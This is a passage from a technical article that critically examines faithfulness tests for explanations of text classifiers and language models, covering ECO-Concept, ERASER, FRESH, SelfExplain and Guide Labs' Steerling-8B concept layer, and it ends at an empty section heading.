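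Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on seven datasets, four of reviews (restaurants, beer, hotels and films) and one each of news topics, true and fake news on Twitter, and the purposes of scientific citations. It matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven, so the bottleneck that lowered EDUCE's accuracy did not lower ECO-Concept's. Three of the datasets include human concept labels, such as ratings for food and service. On those, ECO-Concept was slightly more accurate than a concept bottleneck model, which learns to predict the human labels first and then the class from them (0.697 against 0.669 on restaurants, 0.885 against 0.883 on beer and 0.981 against 0.979 on hotels).

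A language model judged that only 60% to 85% of the 20 concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset, though this was more than the 20% to 45% for ProtoTEx, an older prototype model. Removing the distinctiveness loss reduced the share of distinct concepts on every dataset. On restaurant reviews, the share fell from 60% to 30%, while accuracy fell only from 0.704 to 0.699.

Training rewards concepts that a language model can describe, so scores from a language model are weak evidence that people understand them. Sun and colleagues therefore ran three studies with paid participants. In one, people saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that didn't belong to the same concept. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63% to 85% with Cockatiel, the best overall of three older methods. In another study,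 participants rated ECO-Concept's concepts highest for clarity and comprehensibility.

The last study asked people to predict the model's output for 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories. Explanations from ECO-Concept raised their accuracy from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news. With Cockatiel's explanations, accuracy was 96.7% and 83.3%. Three people judged each text, so each percentage with explanations is based on 60 answers, and ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer and two on news. The study is good evidence that concept explanations help people predict a model, but not that ECO-Concept's help more than Cockatiel's.

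ECO-Concept uses a language model instead of people to annotate texts. With 20 concepts and 100 texts for each, the model may have to annotate up to 2,000 texts in the first round. Sun and colleagues put the total cost at about 22% more than Cockatiel's. The finished classifier runs without a language model. Automatic annotation also supplied the concepts for Steerling-8B, a much larger model that generates text.

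The objection about agreement with annotators also applies here, with GPT-4o in place of the lawyers, but it is weaker. ECO-Concept's final layer receives only the concept totals, so bringing a concept closer to GPT-4o's description also changes what the prediction is based on. The description may still be wrong. It summarises the ten texts that activate the concept most, and a concept that GPT-4o calls "crisp taste" might also respond weakly to many unrelated words. Those weak responses would add up in a long review. Sun and colleagues don't report removing any concepts to see which predictions change.

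A bottleneck can thus make a classifier use its memory without links, and a language model can help make the items readable, but neither can supply a particular expert's reasons. A lawyer may need to know whether a clause is unfair because it allows termination without notice or because it gives no grounds for termination. The memory then needs items that express that distinction, and the lawyer needs at least some clauses linked to the right items to check that the model applies them correctly.

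## How can the two kinds of explanation be tested?

An explanation can be tested by changing the model's input or memory and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines relevance scores as faithful only if they predict the measured effects of a chosen set of changes, within a stated tolerance. The changes can be to the text, such as masking a word, or to a variable inside the model, such as the strength of a concept. Scores may predict the effects of one set of changes but not another.

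### Removing words and keeping words

Suppose an explanation marks a set of words r in a text x, and f is the probability of the class that the model predicted. The two standard tests are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)  and  sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

If removing "good soup" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.95 to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the probability is 0.92 when the model sees only "good soup", sufficiency is 0.03. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score, because the model should stay almost as confident when it sees only the marked words.

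The tests catch different mistakes. In the classifier where "great" or "wonderful" is enough, and the one where "must" and "see" count only together, the scores are:

| Marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "great" only | 0 | 0 |
| "great" and "wonderful" | 1 | 0 |
| "must" only | 1 | 1 |
| "must" and "see" | 1 | 0 |

"Great" passes the sufficiency test although the explanation omits an equally good word. "Must" passes the comprehensiveness test although it achieves nothing alone.

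*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers that mark their evidence, removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the drops in the classifier's predicted probability. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, this average, called comprehensiveness, was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME also had the best sufficiency, at 0.093 against 0.330 for random scores (lower is better). However, attention's rankings best matched the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417, while LIME's scored 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random rankings.

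### Training a fresh classifier

Another test trains a new classifier on the marked words alone. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called FRESH, which scores the words using one model and any attribution method, extracts the highest-scoring ones, and trains a separate classifier on the extracts. On film reviews, the best extracts contained 30% of the text and gave an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text. On single sentences about films, extracts of 20% gave 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text, but 20% of an average sentence in that dataset is only three or four words.

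As in other rationale-selection models, the extracts faithfully explain the classifier that reads them. They are much weaker evidence about the model that scored the words, and Jain and colleagues say that those scores need not be faithful. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), a new classifier reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews using only the words picked by the attribution method DeepLift, compared with 96.9 for full reviews. The picked words evidently contain enough information for the task, but the original classifier may still have used others.

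For the reverse test, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, repeatedly masked the words that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model, and checked whether accuracy fell further than with random masking. They tried four attribution methods on eight datasets, and how faithful a method looked depended on both the model and the task.

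Retraining can hide the importance of a redundant word. If "wonderful" usually accompanies "great", a model retrained without "great" can learn to use "wonderful" instead and perform just as well, even if the original model relied entirely on "great". *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises this problem and adds that the retrained model is not the one users have.

### Are shortened texts a fair test?

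Deleting words can produce a text unlike any in the training data, and the tests don't show whether the model's confidence fell for that reason or because the evidence is gone.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection is imprecise. For one trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is clear because only the input changed. Their own objection is that the resulting scores depend on arbitrary factors, while people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data. For example, if BERT is trained to classify single words by sentiment and each prediction is explained by swapping the word for a mask token, the comparison is always with the model's output for the mask alone. No training example determined that output, so it depends largely on factors such as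 the random seed.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words affects accuracy by removing the same random words in five ways. For BERT on sentences about films, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. For models trained in the ordinary way, they recommend using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed words.

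Their main remedy is to make shortened texts familiar to the model by training on them. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text that keeps its label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on shortened ones by up to 22.9 points. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 82 to 75 points and raised that of integrated gradients from 34 to 43. LIME stayed ahead, but a third of its original lead had come from how the model handled unfamiliar text.

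Developers who can't retrain a model can have a second model replace the marked words with plausible ones. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the resulting texts resembled the training data, and that attribution methods ranked differently under this test than under deletion or masking. Anyone claiming that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to state how the words were removed. In newer generative models, masking by different methods' scores can also remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects the scores for the expected loss of information.

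High scores are also easy to manufacture. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a classifier in a program that detects shortened texts and changes the classifier's answers only for those. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing F1. A method can also score well without such manipulation. Hase and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, and one that drew random sets of words and kept the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Many sets of words can be sufficient for the same prediction, so passing this test doesn't show which words mattered.

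### The same tests for a memory

If a classifier uses its memory to compute the label, a developer can delete, replace or edit items in the memory, just as with words in the input. The small memory classifier from earlier compared the soup review with "great food", "long wait" and "the menu". It gave "great food" a weight of 0.73 and the positive label a probability of 0.61.

| Change to the memory | Probability of positive |
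|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Delete "great food" | 0.27 |
| Replace it with a random phrase, "blue chairs", at (0, 0) | 0.32 |
| Keep its weight, but give it the content of "long wait" | 0.27 |
| Keep only "great food" | 0.73 |
| Empty the memory | 0.73 |

Deleting "great food" gives it a comprehensiveness of 0.34, mostly because its weight shifts to "long wait". Replacing it with "blue chairs" keeps the number of items constant, but "blue chairs" fits the review badly, so "long wait" gains weight again. Editing the top item's content while holding the weights fixed avoids this shift and shows that the final layer uses that content, even though "great food" itself favours neither label.

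A sufficiency test for a memory is uninformative without a comparison to an empty memory. Keeping only "great food" gives a sufficiency of −0.12, meaning the model becomes more confident than before, but the empty memory does equally well because the review's own vector is enough for the prediction.

Retraining without an item measures its influence during training. The developer has to remove near-duplicates together, or the remaining copies will hide the effect.

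If the model doesn't use the memory when it predicts, deleting, replacing or editing the memory's items can't change the label. Comprehensiveness is then 0 for every item, so it can't distinguish good items from bad ones. The developer can still retrain the model, but must decide what to leave out. Removing "great food" from the store alone can affect the retrained model only if the store helps to train the encoder, as it does in SelfExplain. Removing the reviews that contain the phrase from the training data tests their influence on the classifier. The developer can also edit the input and check whether the search results change, which tests the claim that the retrieved item resembles this review.

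Tests of this kind on text seem rare. Nti ran one, though not on a shared store, and the contract studies reported none.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies language models that read supplied documents. It asks a model to state which texts it relied on and compares the statement with whether each text influenced the answer. The model makes an omission error when it leaves out a text that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it names one that did not. A list of retrieved items can fail in the same ways, by showing a top item that had no effect on the label or by leaving out many low-weight items that together determined it.

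An explanation may still have picked the right text even if removing that text has little effect on the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that various methods had identified as the source of a model's output. The effect was limited for all methods, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. Similarly, removing the retrieved items may have little effect on a memory classifier that can reach its answer from the input alone.

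### Phrases that carry the label

If the model doesn't use the memory to make its prediction, a developer might still test sufficiency by giving the retrieved phrases to a classifier and checking whether it predicts the same label. When that label is positive, a phrase like "great food" will almost certainly pass, whatever the review said.

A program could generate explanations without reading the review, by printing a random compliment whenever the classifier outputs "positive" and a random complaint whenever it outputs "negative". A second classifier that reads only these phrases could recover the first one's label every time, so if the first is right on 92% of reviews, the second is too. The explanations would get a perfect score on a test of how well they predict the first classifier's label, even though they contain no information about why any review got its label.

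Similarity search has a milder form of this advantage. Training an encoder to separate two classes tends to move texts of the same class closer together, so a review's nearest phrases usually share its predicted label. SelfExplain goes further by training its second classifier to predict the label from those phrases.

A fair test compares retrieved phrases with random phrases from the same predicted class. If a classifier recovers 93% of the labels from the retrieved phrases and 91% from the random ones, only the 2-point difference can be due to the choice of phrase. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes REV, which measures how much label-relevant information an explanation adds to what the input already contains. For retrieved phrases, some of that added information may just be the label.

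Words from the input can also reveal the label without explaining the prediction. Jain and colleagues showed people short passages from 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. People were right 92% of the time with passages selected by FRESH, 84% with random passages of the same length, and 99% with passages that other people had marked as evidence. On MultiRC, where people had to judge whether an answer to a question was true, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH passages, 65% with random ones, and 87% with those marked by people. Tests of attribution therefore need random passages as a control, just as tests of retrieval need random phrases.

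### Do methods of the same kind agree?

No test is decisive, and developers can't count on agreement between methods instead. The comparison by Krishna and colleagues showed that input attribution methods often disagree. This is partly because the methods measure different things.

Methods that rank training examples also disagree, but how much depends on the measure. Schoenegger and Roth found that one method can often predict which of two documents another method of the same type prefers. But when they compared complete rankings of 1,000 documents, only the two methods based on text embeddings agreed strongly. Plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a rank correlation near zero, though each predicted the other's preferences well.

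Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. Their prediction test suggests another possibility. For each prompt, it fits

P(second method prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · d)),

where d is the standardised difference between the first method's scores for documents a and b. The fitted weight w can be negative. If two methods rank documents identically for one prompt and in reverse order for the next, their average rank correlation is 0, but each predicts the other perfectly. High predictability therefore doesn't guarantee that two methods would show a reader the same examples.

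The differences between types were stable across seven base models and five tasks. To find their source, Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbours in 60 comparisons. The word-matching method BM25 often matched instructions that recur throughout the data, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples with the same structure. Some gradient and embedding neighbourhoods mixed refusals of unsafe requests with answers about when a model's knowledge ends. These are the same kind of response on different topics, so a reader who saw only the retrieved texts might not recognise what connected them.

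Agreement would not prove faithfulness in any case. Two similarity searches with similar encoders can return the same irrelevant phrase.

### Can anyone predict the model from its explanation?

A simulation test measures whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

In Jain and colleagues' study, people guessed the correct label, regardless of what the model had predicted. In the ECO-Concept study, people predicted the model's outputs, and concept explanations helped them considerably. But if people predict the label of the same text that is being explained, an explanation such as "great food" reveals the answer. This is less likely if they are asked about a different input.

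Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran such a test with a language model as the judge instead of people. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some the passages don't answer. Three small language models answered both questions in each pair. The judge, GPT-5-mini, read the first question and a model's answer to it, then predicted that model's answer to the second. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer.

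Some explanations came from MExGen, an attribution method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template turned its top result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence. The models generated others themselves, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

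| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Choosing the right sentence mattered, since random sentences gave a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama. But the results depend heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama's top sentence shrank from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while reasoning still gave 17.9. With the top-sentence explanations, the two judges made exactly the same prediction in only 29% of cases. Oddly, adding the top word to the top sentence lowered the gain for every model.

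Sentences and reasoning might help for the simpler reason that they show the judge part of the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for the judge contain the questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence may therefore give the judge the answer to the second question, which a single word rarely does. This would also explain why one model's reasoning helped the judge predict other models. Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two, so most of its benefit had little to do with Llama.

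Hong and Roth leave open how closely such a judge resembles human readers, who can misread even an accurate explanation. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured highlights. The participants believed that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact, and they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. The highlights were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP for the other 36.

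The colours of neighbouring words affected how important a word was rated, although only its own colour should have mattered. With random highlights, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two form a familiar phrase. When neighbouring words didn't belong together, a strong colour on one made the other seem less important. SHAP highlights also produced both effects, but with these the neighbour on the right raised or lowered the rating of a word in the same phrase. Word length and capital letters also influenced the ratings.

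Jacovi and colleagues asked only how important a word seemed, so their study doesn't show whether the distortion leads people to mispredict the model. But it does give a reason to highlight "New York" as one unit with one score, because separate scores for the two words can pass every removal test and still mislead readers about how much "York" mattered.

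## What do models that give both kinds show?

A classifier can explain one prediction both by scoring phrases in its input and by retrieving phrases from a memory. The two explanations can agree without confirming each other. For example, SelfExplain, the classifier that explained the soup review with both "the good soup" and "great food", is trained to push both explanations towards the same label.

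### How SelfExplain scores a phrase

The phrases that a parser finds for Rajagopal and colleagues are nested, so the soup review yields both "the good soup" and, inside it, "good". SelfExplain represents phrase j by uⱼ, the average of its words' final vectors, and the whole text by the encoder's single vector, u. Its local layer then calculates

tⱼ = g(uⱼ) − g(u),  sⱼ = softmax(Vtⱼ + b)  and  rⱼ = P(c) − sⱼ(c),

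where g turns negative numbers into 0, V and b are learned, c is the predicted class and P(c) is the main classifier's probability for it. The result, rⱼ, is the phrase's relevance score.

The paper describes tⱼ as the input without phrase j, which requires subtracting the phrase from the whole, but its formula subtracts the whole from the phrase. Suppose the whole text is (1, 2), the phrase is (0, 2), and the two numbers in the result are the scores for the negative and positive classes. The main classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.73. Subtracting the phrase from the whole gives (1, 0), which lowers that probability to 0.27, so the phrase's relevance is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The printed formula gives (−1, 0), which leaves the probability at 0.73, so the relevance is 0.

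This may not matter in practice, because the model learns V, and reversing the sign of every entry in V has the same effect as reversing the subtraction. A more serious doubt is whether subtracting in either order removes the phrase at all, since the encoder has already mixed information between the words. Training doesn't compare the result with a real deletion either. The local layer is trained to predict the correct label from a weighted sum of all the sⱼ, and the classifier never runs on a text with the phrase missing.

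The scores take very little computation because they need no extra runs of the encoder. Training with both explanation layers was about 9% slower and used 3% more memory.

### Retrieval and the joint loss

For each training phrase in SelfExplain's memory, the vector q averages the words' vectors from the learned table at the start of the network, before any mixing. The text's own vector, u, comes from the other end. SelfExplain turns their cosines into probabilities:

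p(q | x) = e^cos(u, q) / Σ e^cos(u, q′),

where the sum runs over the whole store. It keeps the top K phrases, with K set to 5 or 10 in the main experiments. The word vectors change during training, so the program recalculates the stored vectors at regular intervals.

Only the ranking of these probabilities is informative. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the best match is at most e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the worst. In a store of 100,000 phrases, even a perfect match would have a probability below 0.01%.

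The small second classifier receives a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases' vectors. The total loss is

L = L_main + α · L_retrieval + β · L_local,

with α and β both set to 0.1 in the reported results. All three terms measure errors on the same correct label, and no term concerns which phrases suit which sentence.

Adding the extra layers changed classification accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 percentage points across five datasets of short texts. Measured against the main classifier's labels, the local layer's labels had an F1 of 96.6% and the retrieval layer's had an F1 of 100%. Rajagopal and colleagues take this agreement as validation of the explanations. But all three layers were trained on the same target, so they would probably agree even if the phrases did not explain the prediction.

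### Why did retrieved phrases score 0.93?

Rajagopal and colleagues tested the explanations with the FRESH procedure, in which a new classifier reads only the explanation. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. Each explanation contained at most two phrases and was at most a fifth as long as the sentence.

| What the new classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.90 |
| SelfExplain's retrieved phrases | 0.93 |
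| SelfExplain's local phrases | 0.84 |
| Words chosen by attention | 0.81 |
| Words chosen by gradient, better of two versions | 0.70 |

The 0.84 is a good result for a few words taken from the sentence. The 0.93 is more surprising, because researchers usually treat the full text's score as an upper limit. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases are relevant enough to help disambiguate the sentence.

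There is a simpler possibility, which is that the phrases reveal SelfExplain's own prediction. SelfExplain classified about 95% of validation sentences correctly with either encoder. If its phrases always gave away its answer, the new classifier could reach roughly 0.95 by learning which phrases go with which answer. The 0.90 is what the new classifier, based on the older encoder BERT, achieved by reading the sentences itself. The extra three points could therefore be a better classifier's answers reaching a weaker one. (The comparison is rough, because the 0.93 comes from the test set and the 95% from the validation set.)

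The design makes this leak likely because training rewards the retrieval layer for retrieving phrases that predict the label, even though the main classifier never uses those phrases. Rajagopal and colleagues don't report a comparison with random phrases from the same predicted class.

Their examples also suggest that the retrieved phrases add little information beyond the label. In one negative sentence, a film "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative." The local layer picks "comprehensible" and "the lack of", which at least point to the complaint about the story. Retrieval returns "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". These would fit a complaint about the acting or the music equally well, so a reader who already knows the label learns nothing from them about the narrative.

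Other retrieved phrases don't match the sentiment of the input. For "very bad", SelfExplain returned "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant", and for "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining" it returned "mesmerizing portrait". About half of the 13 examples in the appendix appear to have this mismatch. The appendix doesn't give the predicted labels, so some of these could be classification errors. But a phrase's vector could also predict the correct label in a way that its words don't suggest. A new classifier could then learn that "held my interest" tends to accompany bad reviews, and the phrase would pass the test even though it would mislead human readers.

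### Deleted phrases and human judges

The local phrases did better in a separate test. Deleting the top ones from 50 sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14 points, or seven sentences, and human annotators' accuracy by 7 points. But Rajagopal and colleagues didn't delete random phrases for comparison, and some deletions left hardly any text. "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" became "unflinch", which the classifier labelled positive. In another sentence, a list of a film's qualities ended with "all astounding". Deleting only "the acting" from the start of the list changed the label from positive to negative, although the praise remained. Changes like this may reflect how the classifier handles broken sentences more than which phrase mattered.

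In the human study, 14 graduate students in computer science judged explanations of 50 sentences. They compared SelfExplain with influence functions and a gradient method, without knowing which method produced each explanation. SelfExplain gained 32% for adequately justifying the prediction and 29% for being understandable, and it got the highest ratings for trust. The judges saw the correct and predicted labels next to each explanation, so these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

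In a smaller test, three judges predicted the classifier's output for 16 sentences, and the explanations improved their predictions by an average of 22%. The classifier had misclassified half of these sentences, so a phrase like "empty theatres" could have helped a great deal just by revealing the predicted label.

Rajagopal and colleagues also found that the retrieved phrases can be more stable than the local ones. For "a very charming and often affecting journey", the top local phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". When they removed "very" and added "of people" at the end, "of people" became the top local phrase, but the retrieved phrases, which included "submerged" and "that extravagantly", didn't change. Stability is desirable in an explanation, but a memory that returned the same phrases for most positive sentences would also be stable. The appendix gives the same phrase,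 about eating a Reese's without the peanut butter, as the explanation for two unrelated sentences.

### A model that learns what a missing word is

SelfExplain does not learn to represent a text with one of its phrases missing, and its memory plays no part in the prediction. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is an attempt to improve on both points. Its developer, the company Guide Labs, presented it in August 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For a passage it writes, the model provides relevance scores for the input tokens, a list of contributing concepts and a list of similar training texts. All the figures below are Guide Labs' own and need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

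Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning where it is most confident.

The mask token is a natural attribution baseline because during training it replaces every kind of word. Guide Labs calculates relevance with integrated gradients, using the mask's vector as the starting point. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no such baseline.

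This answers the usual objection to the baseline itself. Guide Labs also says the model was trained on every state along the path from the mask to the word, but it was trained only on the two ends.

The paper defines a token's relevance as the change in the output when a mask replaces that token, but it calculates relevance with integrated gradients. The two methods can give different numbers, as they did for "great" and "wonderful". Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability during training, but none of them tests whether the scores predict the effect of masking, as the paper's definition of faithfulness requires.

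Masking too many tokens during training can also damage a model. In the main run, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, started falling when about half the tokens were masked and eventually fell to roughly a quarter below its peak. Guide Labs then trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens, with masking rates spread evenly and more mathematics and code in the data. MMLU accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

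### Concepts and an unexplained remainder

Between the network's last layer and its output matrix, Steerling-8B has a concept layer, which splits the vector h for each token into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the model detects that concept. The vector u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is whatever remains. The score of an output word with vector w is then

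h · w = k · w + u · w + ε · w.

Suppose h is (1, 2) and the output vector of "delicious" is (0, 2), so the word scores 4. A named concept for food quality contributes (0, 0.8) to h, the unnamed concepts contribute (0.5, 0.7), and the remainder is (0.5, 0.5). These parts add 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0 to the score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* emphasises that this division is exact. That proves little, because ε is defined as whatever part of h is left over. If the food concept contributed the absurd vector (0, −3) instead, its share would be −6, the remainder's would be 8.6, and the total would still be 4. Guide Labs recognises that the remainder could account for most of the prediction, in which case the concepts would explain very little of it, even though the division is exact.

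Training therefore discourages the model from depending on the remainder. One loss teaches the unnamed concepts to reconstruct whatever the correct named concepts leave out. The program also drops ε at random, in 10% of cases during the main run and 30% later. The resulting measure, concept contribution, is

(|k · w| + |u · w|) / (|k · w| + |u · w| + |ε · w|).

It is 0.75 for "delicious" in the example and averaged 0.876 for Steerling-8B after the further training.

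The 88% covers named and unnamed concepts together, and there are about three times as many unnamed ones, so it doesn't mean that 88% of each prediction is explained in words. If the named concepts contributed 1 to a score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 0.875, but a reader could name the concepts behind only an eighth of the score. The measure also uses absolute values, which can hide cancellation. If concepts contributed +5 and −5 and the remainder +1, the measure would be 0.91, even though the remainder accounts for the entire score of 1.

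Guide Labs tried removing the remainder. This raises concept contribution to 1 by construction, but it made the model so much less capable that Guide Labs kept the remainder. The two sets of concepts evidently didn't cover everything the model needs.

The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. That list is manageable for one token, but a 100-token passage could involve thousands of entries, so Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over the passage and ranks the totals.

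### Where the concept names come from

Training a model on named concepts requires texts with concept labels. Guide Labs produced the labels with a system called Atlas, in which language models do nearly all the annotation. One model gave 44 million short passages about 10 to 15 tags each. For example, a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon received "video-games", "how-to" and "streaks". A clustering program then sorted the roughly 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together.

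A language model checked the groups for coherence, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 of them. Guide Labs then had the model name the rest and merged near-duplicates in up to three rounds. In each round, a program linked concepts whose cosine similarity was above a threshold, set at 0.95 in the first round, 0.90 in the second and 0.85 in the third. The final library has 33,732 labels. All but 126 are for subject matter, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment.

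A smaller model then learned to apply these labels and annotated the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages. Its labels are noisy. A language model rated their relevance to new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, and they averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for labels taken directly from the original tags.

The labels also apply to a passage as a whole and don't mark the words that express the concept. During training, Steerling-8B combines its estimates for the masked tokens of a passage as

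1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where kₜ is the estimated probability that the concept is present at token t. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.71. A high estimate at any one token is enough, so the loss can't correct a model that detects the right concept at the wrong word.

Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Annotators saw only the words most typical of the passages with a given label and tried to name the concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second stage, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. The ratings are encouraging, but 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library.

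Names that fit groups of passages may not fit the vectors that Steerling-8B learned. To test this, Guide Labs projected each concept's vector onto the vocabulary and asked a language model to rate how well the top words matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A name can also be correct but incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The concept layer would calculate the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader would attribute all of it to sports.

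### Similar training texts

Steerling-8B gives its third kind of explanation by searching the training corpus for passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs says these matches show similarity but do not establish that the passages caused the output.

Guide Labs' own requirement is that the similarity should come from the encoder behind the prediction, and the system meets it only indirectly. The stored vectors come from the smaller model that annotated the corpus, so they can't be compared directly with Steerling-8B's internal vectors. Another small network learns to translate from one to the other. The search results therefore depend on how the annotation model represents texts and how good the translation is, as well as on which texts Steerling-8B represents similarly.

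Guide Labs reports that the search finds the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. But each query in that test was itself a stored passage, and the right answer was that same passage. The test shows that compressing each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 did little harm. It doesn't measure how well the translation from Steerling-8B's vectors works, or whether the results help anyone understand an output.

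The memory that Steerling-8B uses to make a prediction is therefore its set of concepts. Like SelfExplain, it does not use the training texts when predicting, so deleting the whole index would not change a word it writes.

### Steering as a test of the concepts

If a concept's vector means what its name suggests, adding more of it should make the text reflect that concept more. Guide Labs calls this steering, and does it by adding the vector to the model's internal state at several layers while the model writes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model judged passages for 72 random concepts. It gave each passage one score from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and another for how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

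| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brings out the concept, more strongly than asking for it in the prompt does. But the text reads worse, so steering's combined score is only about the same as the score for prompting before the further training.

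In the model from the main run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the model never having seen an added concept vector during training, and so added short phases that taught the model to respond to such vectors. One loss trains the model to detect the added concept, and another trains it to give high probability to words typical of that concept. In a smaller experiment comparing models trained with and without these phases, the phases raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14, with little effect on other abilities.

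This makes steering more useful as a control but weaker as evidence about explanations, because the model now produces words about cooking when someone adds the cooking vector partly because training rewarded that. Testing whether the cooking concept caused a particular word in an unsteered passage would require reducing the concept's activation there and comparing the change in the text with the change predicted from its contribution. The test must also specify what happens to the remainder, ε, because if the program recalculates ε after changing k, the three parts still add up to h and the output stays the same.

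### What the explanations cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. Guide Labs says those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling-8B. That makes the result respectable, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the concept layer alone lowers the score, because the models also differ in data and design.

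Guide Labs made a more direct comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. It found a small shift in how performance improved with computation, and no sign that the penalty grew with model size. The layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and about 4% in Steerling-8B, so its share falls as models grow. In these experiments, larger models and more training data also improved all four interpretability measures. None of those measures covers the faithfulness of the input scores, so they can't be used to tell whether faithfulness also improves with scale.

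### Adding both kinds to an existing model

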